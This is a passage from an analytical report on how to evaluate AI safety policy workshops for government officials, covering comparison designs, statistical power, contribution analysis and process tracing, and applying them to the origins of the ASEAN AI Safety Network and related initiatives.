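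It is better to give participants a task. Before the workshop, each official could get a half-page scenario about an AI agent in a hospital's booking system and ten minutes to write down whom they would call, what they would ask and what they would tell the public. They would get a different scenario on the last day and another three months later. Half the participants should get the first two scenarios in reverse order, in case one is easier. Someone who doesn't know when each answer was written can then mark them all against the same list.

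The test three months later matters most, because officials need to remember what they learned, such as whom to call, long after the workshop. It is also the test participants are most likely to skip. Suppose 12 of 20 participants reply and score 70% on average. If the other eight would have scored 40%, the average for all 20 would be 58%. The organiser should report how many people replied and compare their earlier scores with those of the people who did not.

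### Three ways to get a comparison

To find out whether a workshop changed policy, organisers need to compare what participating governments did afterwards with what similar governments did without the workshop. Tests of participants measure only what they learned.

If 40 suitable ministries apply for 20 places, the organiser can allocate the places by lottery and get a comparison group at almost no cost. The organiser then follows all 40 and, as in the Brazilian study, compares the ministries that were invited with those that were not, whether or not the invited ones attended. If a funder insists on inviting certain governments, the organiser can reserve places for them, as long as they are left out of the comparison.

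Organisers of regional workshops usually want participants to share what they learned with their neighbours. If they do, governments that missed out in the lottery will also improve, and comparing the two groups will make the workshop look less effective than it was.

Staggered dates are easier to defend politically, because everyone gets a place and the lottery decides only who goes first. The organiser could train ten governments in March and the other ten a year later. But the comparison ends when the second group attends, so a one-year gap would reveal little about a law that takes two years to pass. Waiting governments may also put off their plans until they have attended, which would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

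Without a lottery, the organiser can match each participating ministry with a similar one that did not take part. For instance, both might be digital ministries in countries of similar income, with no AI strategy and no office for incident reports. The organiser should choose the pairs before anyone knows what the ministries did afterwards. Enthusiasm is much harder to match than income, so the best matches are ministries that accepted an invitation and then lost their place. Their situation is similar to that of the young Sri Lankans who missed the peace workshop because of budget cuts.

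Whatever the design, organisers have to look equally hard for policy changes in both groups. If they phone participants every month but only check the other governments' websites, they will hear about more changes among participants even if both groups changed policy equally often.

### Why 15 countries per group are too few

Suppose an organiser decides by lottery which countries attend, with 15 countries in each group, and the workshop raises the share that adopt a rule on AI incidents from 20% to 40%. Doubling the adoption rate would be a remarkable success, but a study this small would probably not detect it.

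The chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size is its statistical power. In this example, it is about 23% at the usual 5% significance level, so the organiser would fail to find a significant difference more than three times out of four. Researchers normally aim for 80%. An approximate formula gives the number of countries needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

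The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. The second bracket measures how much adoption varies by chance, and the last is the difference the organiser hopes to detect. Two groups of roughly 80 would require about 160 countries, which is most of the world and far more than ASEAN and the African Union have combined.

If the result were as expected, with adoption by three countries in one group and six in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +52 percentage points. The result would therefore be consistent with the workshop having either discouraged adoption or greatly increased it.

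A significant result from such a small study would also be misleading. With 15 countries per group, the difference must be at least about 32 points to reach significance. If the true effect is 20 points, any significant result will exaggerate it. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a very large effect reported from only a few governments.

Counting agencies instead of countries gives the organiser more information, but the gain is limited because agencies that share a cabinet and a budget tend to act alike. If each of the 15 countries in a group sends four agencies, the group has 60 agencies. If the correlation between agencies in the same country is 0.5, the organiser has to divide 60 by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5, so the 60 agencies provide as much information as 24 unrelated ones.

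Organisers could also measure a step that a workshop can affect more strongly. If the share of governments with a public address for reporting AI incidents rose from 20% to 70%, about a dozen governments per group would be enough to detect the change. But that increase would be five times the effect of the tax session on Brazilian mayors. An organiser with one workshop will usually have to do without statistical proof and look closely at what happened in each country.

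### Explaining a change in one country

Imagine that Arvania, the invented country with the port, adopts a rule on reporting AI incidents 14 months after one of its officials attended a workshop. Contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne developed, is a way to examine whether the workshop had a real part in this. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* recommends it for programmes that began with a theory of change and leave little room for experiments. It has six steps, which here would be:

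1. Ask a specific question, such as whether the workshop helped bring about Arvania's rule, and decide how sure the answer needs to be.
2. Write down each step that should have led from the workshop to the rule, what each step depended on, and what else could have produced the rule.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists, such as emails, drafts and earlier research.
4. Write the most convincing account that this evidence allows, and mark its weak points.
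5. Look for new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the account, and return to step 5 if it is still weak.

Befani and Mayne (2014) argue in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that the claim stands only if the theory is plausible, the workshop went ahead as planned, the expected steps happened, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. In Arvania, for example, the minister may have read about the Medicare breach, or a foreign adviser may have brought a draft. These explanations don't necessarily rule out the workshop, which may have given an official the idea while the breach gave her minister a reason to care. The evaluator then asks whether the workshop was an essential part of that combination.

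Contribution analysis works best when the organiser knows which change to look for. In outcome harvesting, by contrast, the evaluator collects changes that have already happened and works backwards to find out whether the programme contributed, as BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting* explains. This suits a workshop whose participants went home to ten governments with different priorities, because some of the most useful changes may be unplanned. The standard guide is *Outcome Harvesting* (2012), by Ricardo Wilson-Grau and Heather Britt.

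Each change needs a description specific enough to check. "The workshop strengthened AI governance in Arvania" is too vague. A better version would be: "In May 2028, Arvania's cyber agency told all ministries to report AI incidents to its duty desk within 24 hours. An official who had attended the workshop wrote the first draft, using the template from the second day." The evaluator then asks someone who knows about the change but is independent of the organiser to confirm it, such as a lawyer in Arvania's justice ministry who worked on the instruction. Outcome Mapping, a website for evaluators, calls this substantiation. Evaluators have to judge how much confirmation a claim needs, and the draft *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool* (Wilson-Grau, Serpe and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help them.

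Collecting examples of policy changes after a workshop can exaggerate its effect, because evaluators who look for successes tend to find them. If an organiser reports four changes, readers need to know whether five governments took part or 50. The evaluator should contact every participating government, including those where nothing seems to have happened, and ask about harm as well. For example, a new AI rule might have taken staff away from an already understaffed cybersecurity team.

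### Which clues count?

Neither method determines how much a particular email or interview proves, so Befani and Mayne add process tracing. The evaluator asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the workshop had contributed to the policy change, and if it had not.

Some evidence can rule out an explanation. If the first draft of Arvania's rule is six months older than the workshop, the workshop can't have prompted the rule, although it may have changed some of the wording. Evaluators call this a hoop test, because an explanation that doesn't fit through the hoop is rejected. If the draft dates from after the workshop, the explanation passes, but this proves little because the draft could have been written then for other reasons.

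A smoking gun is a clue that would be very unlikely under any other explanation. For example, if a misspelt job title in the workshop's template also appeared in Arvania's rule, it would be hard to explain without the template. If the mistake isn't in the rule, the workshop may still have contributed, because somebody in Arvania may have corrected the spelling.

Most evidence is weaker than this, and praise from participants is among the weakest. An official who enjoyed the trip and would like to go again will probably say the workshop helped whether or not it did, so her praise should hardly change an evaluator's mind.

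### From 20% to 56%: matching text in a new rule

Bayes' rule, which served earlier to combine an official's estimate with a new study, can also show how far a clue should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.2 that the workshop contributed to the wording of Arvania's rule. He then finds that a long passage matches the workshop's template. He thinks the chance of such a match is 0.5 if the workshop contributed and 0.1 if it did not. The new probability is:

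(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.56

If 100 governments were in Arvania's position, the workshop would have contributed in 20 of them, and ten of those would have matching text. It would not have contributed in the other 80, but eight of those would have matching text anyway. So the workshop would have contributed in ten of the 18 governments with a match. Matching text therefore raises the probability that the workshop contributed from 20% to slightly more than half, which is far from proof.

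If the evaluator had looked for a match and found none, the probability would have dropped from 0.2 to about 0.12. He should report that result too.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.1, which is only a judgement. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, works through a similar case of one organisation influencing another's strategy. She puts the chance that a large amount of text would match without influence at 0.05, or between 0.05 and 0.15 for a more cautious evaluator. Applying that range to Arvania gives answers from about 0.71 down to 0.45. An evaluator should publish the whole range so that critics can see which number to dispute.

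The biggest threat to the calculation is a shared source. If the organiser copied the passage from an older OECD guide that every digital ministry already had, many governments would have used the same words without the workshop. If the chance of a match without the workshop is really 0.4, then 32 of the 80 other governments have matching text. Only ten of the 42 governments with a match, or about 24%, owe it to the workshop, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from finding one.

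An evaluator who studies only the organiser's documents can easily miss an older source for a passage that also appears in a policy. Befani warns that people who want a claim to be true forget rival documents or don't look for them, and so underestimate the chance of a coincidence. The evaluator should search older texts for the passage before calculating anything, and ask someone who doubts the claim to estimate that chance. The organiser can help by giving the workshop template a harmless peculiarity that no earlier document shares, such as an odd order for the questions.

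Even if a rule's wording matches the workshop's text exactly, the match shows only where the words came from. Arvania's cabinet may already have decided to make a rule and told an official to find some wording. To claim that the rule wouldn't exist without the workshop, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as minutes showing that nobody had raised the subject before the official returned.

Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Befani gives the example of clues that each have a 0.6 chance of appearing if a claim is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. In Arvania, one such clue would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.27, and six would raise it to 0.74. But if six officials all repeat what their director told them, their accounts are much closer to one clue than to six. Accounts from two people in different ministries who have never discussed the workshop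 with each other would be stronger evidence.

These numbers can make guesswork look like measurement, but they also show where people disagree. Evaluators have used the method on real policies as well as invented ones. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) applied it in Uganda and concluded that it made confidence in such claims easier to examine and easier for others to reproduce. An organiser with little time could do the sums for the two or three most important clues and describe the rest in words.

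### A plan for a small budget

An organiser can do most of this cheaply by starting early. A tenth of AI Safety Asia's $60,000 budget for New Delhi would pay an evaluator for 15 days at $400 a day. In this hypothetical plan, the workshop has ten places and 20 suitable governments have applied.

| When | Main work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before invitations go out | Baseline and written predictions | 4 |
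| 6 months after the workshop | Check whether participants did their task | 3 |
| 18 months | Look for new rules and trace the most promising cases | 5 |
| 36 months | Check what still works, and publish | 3 |

The baseline records the state of policy in all 20 governments before the lottery. A one-page form is enough to cover who receives reports of AI incidents, whether a rule or draft already exists, how many people work on the subject and what the government plans to do in the next year. The last item is particularly useful, because organisers can't later take credit for a plan that was already on the form. The evaluator should save copies of the relevant web pages and drafts, since ministries often replace them.

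The organiser then writes down what she expects from the invited governments and from those not invited. She might predict that at 18 months, four of the ten invited governments and two of the others will have a working address for incident reports. She should also say which findings would make her drop a claim, such as a draft written before the workshop. She sends a dated copy to the evaluator or a public registry before the invitations go out.

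At six months, the evaluator asks whether each participant is still in the job, has briefed anyone, and has completed the task she took home. He asks a contact in each of the other ten governments the same questions, except those about the workshop. He also sends the test message to every address that exists. Six months is too early to expect a new law, but if nobody has even opened the template, the organisers should offer help or stop spending money on follow-up.

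At 18 months, the evaluator looks for government decisions, such as a rule, a budget or a named office. Five days isn't enough to investigate every government, but the evaluator could study two: one that seems to have changed policy because of the workshop, and one that attended and did nothing. Process tracing, which looks for evidence of each step between a cause and its supposed effect, can be used on both. The second case may show that the official who attended moved to another ministry, which a list of successes would leave out.

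Many changes will have disappeared by 36 months. A new minister may have closed the office, or the systems named in the rule may be obsolete. The evaluator repeats the test message and asks when the office last handled a real report.

The evaluator should be someone who did not design or teach the workshop. A university researcher from the region might do the job well and already speak the local languages. A researcher who wants another contract still has a reason to please the organiser, so the agreement should fix the fee in advance and allow the researcher to publish any findings. The organiser can correct factual errors but not remove conclusions. If this is too expensive, two organisers could evaluate each other's workshops.

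The agreement should also set a date for publishing the results, whatever they are. With ten governments in each group, finding little or no difference can't show whether the workshop worked. The evaluator should say so and report the numbers for both groups, along with the original predictions, so that others can combine them with results from elsewhere. Eight workshops of this size that measured the same outcome would have 80 governments in each group, although some would probably be repeats and wouldn't count as new evidence each time. If organisers publish only their successes, the combined estimate will be more precise but will still exaggerate the workshops' effect.

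## What can be traced to the AI workshops held so far?

The most promising policy result to examine is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which the leaders of Southeast Asia's governments agreed to create in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia had a plan for the Network by January 2025, before most of the region's recent AI safety meetings could have had any influence on it. An organiser could still easily present the Network to a funder as its own achievement, because several such meetings took place in the year before the agreement, some with the same officials.

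### What the leaders agreed to

The leaders adopted a declaration rather than a treaty. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025), the Network is voluntary and non-binding. It is meant to support ASEAN's senior digital officials and AI working group by sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping governments develop safeguards. The leaders left its operating rules and funding to their ministers and assigned Malaysia to prepare a formal proposal.

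The Declaration is a decision by governments, so it would count as an outcome of any workshop that helped bring it about. Any help the Network gives an official in Vientiane or Dili would be a further outcome, but that depends on the Network starting work.

| Date | Workshops and reports | Decisions and statements by governments or ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Asia's roundtables begin | |
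| 11 October 2024 | | ASEAN and US leaders issue a statement on safe AI |
| 22 November 2024 | AI Singapore roundtable in Kuala Lumpur | |
| 16–17 January 2025 | | Digital ministers endorse Malaysia's project for a Network |
| March 2025 | AI Safety Asia's roundtables end | |
| 12 August 2025 | US-ASEAN Business Council workshop | |
| 26 August 2025 | AI Safety Asia's report | |
| 26 October 2025 | | Leaders adopt the Declaration |
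| 15–16 January 2026 | | Digital ministers affirm their commitment to start the Network |
| 18 July 2026 | | ASEAN's secretary-general promises formal establishment within the year |

### Bangkok, January 2025

The Network first appears in public at a meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers in Bangkok. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital announced on the meeting's last day, in *ADGMIN 2025* (2025), that the ministers had endorsed five projects for Malaysia to lead that year. One was a declaration establishing the Network, and the others covered data centres, cloud computing, training for 5G workers and cybersecurity. The Star's *Malaysia seeks to lead Asean digital space* (2025) reported the plan on 20 January, so the ministry did not add it to the record afterwards.

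It is less certain how firmly the other governments had committed. In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2025), the ministers welcomed a new working group on AI and an expanded guide to generative AI, but did not mention the Network. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) also dates the endorsement to that meeting, but MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency, had a reason to stress early support.

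MYCentre4IR, a centre hosted by MyDIGITAL, then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other member states. The Declaration followed in October. MyDIGITAL does not credit any workshop in its account of these steps.

### Which meetings came early enough?

The US-ASEAN Business Council's workshop did not prompt the Declaration. It took place almost seven months after the ministers' meeting in Bangkok. The day after the workshop, Malay Mail's *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026* (2025) reported that leaders were due to adopt the Declaration at that summit. (The headline has the wrong year for the summit.) The workshop could still have changed some wording or won over a hesitant official, but there is no public evidence that it did either.

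Many of the people at the Business Council's event were also involved in the Network. InDiplomacy lists keynote speeches by Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's secretary-general, and Adrian Marcellus, the head of MyDIGITAL. Bryan Yeoh of MYCentre4IR sat on the closing panel, and members of ASEAN's working group on AI attended. This overlap doesn't show that the event influenced the Network, because the Business Council had invited people who were already building it. Marcellus also headed the centre that led the feasibility study, and Yeoh had co-written an article in June promoting the Network.

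ASEAN's ministers sometimes credit workshops by name. In their January 2026 statement (ASEAN, 2026), they noted two workshops on online scams held the previous August and September and named the Business Council as a partner in the first, but they did not mention the Council's AI workshop. This is only weak evidence that the AI workshop mattered less to them, since joint statements leave out a great deal.

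AI Safety Asia is harder to rule out as an influence, because its roundtables began four months before the ministers met. Its report came out seven months after that meeting, too late to have prompted the project but two months before the Declaration. On the Brookings website, Chua and colleagues describe their recommendations as "in part developed through" the roundtables, but they write in the report that participants did not directly discuss them. So even a close match between a recommendation and the Declaration would be poor evidence that the roundtables had any influence.

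The report and the Declaration don't match closely in any case. The report differs from most ASEAN documents in its concern with catastrophic risk, whereas CADE's summary of the Declaration lists false information, fraud, cross-border harm and uneven technical capacity. Most participants in AI Safety Asia's survey wanted governments to concentrate on societal risks of this kind, but ASEAN's ministers were already working on scams and didn't need the survey to identify fraud as a problem.

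The best candidate for a traceable effect is a less well-known roundtable, held in Kuala Lumpur on 22 November 2024, eight weeks before the ministers met. AI Singapore organised it with Malaysia's Ministry of Digital and MYCentre4IR, both of which later led the Network. About 30 to 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended, according to Norhashim (2026) in *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance*. A central theme was what Malaysia could do as ASEAN's next chair, including how it could strengthen the region's "collective voice" on AI. Marcellus later said that the Network should give its members a "better voice on the global stage" (quoted by Gonzalez in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*).

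However, almost every regional body promises its members a stronger voice. The recommendations in Norhashim's summary are mostly about Malaysia, such as a stronger National AI Office, better local data and rules for particular industries. None is for a regional safety network. The ministry may also have had the plan before it helped to organise the roundtable, since a project that ministers endorse in January has probably been in preparation for some time. The first dated draft of Malaysia's proposal would help to check this, because if it is older than 22 November, the roundtable did not produce the idea.

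### Whose words are they?

The Network's stated aims changed little after January 2025. The ministry described it then as a platform to facilitate AI safety research, promote the safe development and adoption of AI, and encourage "harmonisation and interoperability" across member states. Yeoh and Jun-E Tan used almost the same words in a June article, which the Tech for Good Institute later republished. The Business Council called for policy harmonisation in August, seven months after the word appeared in Malaysia's description.

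The opening of the Declaration has an even older parallel. ASEAN's (2025) page presenting the text says the leaders reaffirm their "shared interest in unlocking the significant potential of Artificial Intelligence" while mitigating its risks. In January, the digital ministers had described the ASEAN-US leaders' statement of October 2024 as expressing "a mutual interest in unlocking the significant potential of Artificial Intelligence" while mitigating its risks. The drafters probably took the phrase from that statement or from another diplomatic text based on it. The word "reaffirming" also points to an earlier commitment.

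This is a real case of the shared-source problem from the Arvania example. But the parallel covers only one sentence of the preamble and does not show that the United States proposed the Network.

### Would Malaysia have done it anyway?

Malaysia had a strong reason of its own to promote the Network, because the chair of ASEAN changes every year and each chair wants something to show for its term. It made the Network one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables" for 2025. The Philippines took over in 2026. According to *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026), the main new AI text planned for that year's November summit was a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI. Two chairs are too few to establish a pattern, but the change of subject fits the view that the chair's priorities largely decide what leaders adopt.

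ASEAN was also already moving in this direction. It had adopted a guide to AI governance in 2024 and set up its working group by January 2025. Singapore, which chaired the digital ministers during 2024, claimed in MDDI's *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025) that cooperation on AI governance and safety had strengthened that year. The Philippines wanted a common regional framework for AI, and its Presidential Communications Office presented the planned Declaration as a step towards one.

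Malaysia could also find models abroad, where several governments had opened AI safety institutes. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025) argued that a shared network could be more practical than a separate institute in each country, given the region's unequal resources. Yeoh and Tan gave the more urgent reasons that the US and other governments were turning from AI safety towards faster development, and that criminals running scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia had quickly taken up AI.

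These explanations account for the Network reasonably well without a workshop, and Malaysia would probably have proposed something similar even if none of the three organisers had held a meeting. But they don't rule out a workshop's influence, since a minister looking for a project to lead could have heard a good idea at a roundtable.

MYCentre4IR's consultations with member states are more likely to have shaped the Declaration, because the governments consulted could block the text. The Network, for example, may have been made voluntary to secure their agreement. MyDIGITAL does not disclose how many consultations there were, who took part or what changed as a result. The consultations were also closer to negotiation than to a workshop, so even clear evidence of their influence would not show much about the value of teaching officials about AI risk.

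### What has the Network done since?

The ASEAN AI Safety Network has done very little that outsiders can see. Two days after the summit, Malaysia's digital minister said that the Network's headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur early in 2026, according to *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur* (Engku Ab Latif, 2025). In January 2026, *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) confirmed the location, and the digital ministers wrote of their commitment to "operationalise the Network".

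In the same statement, the ministers also called the Network "newly established" and included cooperation with it in their work plan with the World Bank. Six months later, Kao told a meeting in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year". Anyone who read only the January statement could easily have mistaken the Network for a working institution before it formally existed. There seem to be no news reports of a launch since July, although the documents of the November 2026 summit may record one.

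In February 2025, ISIS Malaysia had warned that Malaysia's then-new National AI Office needed to build up its own expertise before it could lead a region, and that many member states lacked the specialists to audit an AI system. It recommended settling the Network's scope, then running training and pilot projects, and only then making the wider network permanent. The delay fits these warnings, but ASEAN has not publicly explained it.

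The ASEAN Regional CERT, a computer emergency response team that Malaysia also coordinates, has got further than the Network. It helps governments exchange warnings about cyber attacks. Its task force first met in August 2024, and by January 2026 all the member states were on its information-sharing platform. The comparison is a little unfair, because exchanging warnings is a narrower job than AI safety, and cybersecurity agencies already knew how to do it. But a government that wants to warn its neighbours about an AI agent in a port's booking system could probably use this channel without waiting for the Network.

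There is no public evidence yet that any government has tested a model, reported an incident or changed a rule through the Network. The digital ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027, which would be a natural time to ask for the Network's budget, staff numbers and a list of what it has done.

### The OECD's toolkit and a note to Geneva

The OECD's workshops in Bangkok had a more modest written purpose, which was to provide material for a policy toolkit. A toolkit is an output, however many governments contribute to it. To find out whether the officials influenced it, an evaluator would compare it with the OECD's earlier guidance and look for advice that first came up in Bangkok. If an official explained that her ministry buys all its software through a central purchasing office, and the toolkit then gained a page on how such offices should question AI suppliers, that would be good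 evidence that she had influenced the OECD. To show that the OECD had influenced a government, the evaluator would need to find a ministry that had used the page to change a contract.

In 2026, a series of workshops linking Latin America, Europe and Canada led to a note addressed to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Getting a government to act on such a note is much harder than sending one. A credible sign of influence would be a delegation repeating a specific request from the note, preferably one that no other group had made. A speech that only shared the note's themes would prove little, because "capacity building" and "inclusion" come up in almost every speech on the subject.

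Later evidence may be more useful than anything said in Geneva. According to Kao, the Dialogue closed with the message that its success would depend partly on what governments did before meeting again the following year. The organisers of the series could therefore choose one request from their note now, record which participating governments already meet it, and check again before the next Dialogue.

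### Military AI: consultations with a text in view

Regional consultations on military AI took place in 2024, before a summit in Seoul produced the "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding text on responsible military use of AI. These consultations are at best a related case, because diplomats and defence officials discussing weapons and command decisions have different concerns from a digital ministry worried about an AI agent on a hospital server.

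The timing is consistent with an effect, unlike that of the Business Council's workshop, because the consultations came before the text. But many other things also happened before Seoul, so an evaluator would need the drafts from before and after each consultation. If, for instance, a sentence on training military lawyers first appeared after one region had asked for it, and no other region or expert group had, that region's consultation probably affected the wording.

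Government endorsements are harder to interpret, because the governments that sent officials to a consultation may already have been supportive. A government can also endorse a non-binding text without changing its own rules. A new rule on testing AI before the army buys it would be a stronger outcome.

### Has anyone evaluated a frontier AI workshop?

A short search found no published evaluation of a frontier AI workshop with a baseline or a comparison group, but the search was too limited to establish that none exists. Organisers and funders may have unpublished evaluations, and the search could easily have missed a report in Spanish or Indonesian.

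The closest published work is the Pakistani lottery experiment on AI workshops for civil servants, which did not test whether participants became better at handling AI risks.

The workshops may have had effects despite the lack of evaluations. The Network's origins can be examined because ministers and news agencies dated their statements about it. But if an official in Manila phoned someone she had met at a workshop and learned of a flaw a day earlier than she otherwise would have, there would be no declaration to study, and the organiser would find out only by asking them both.
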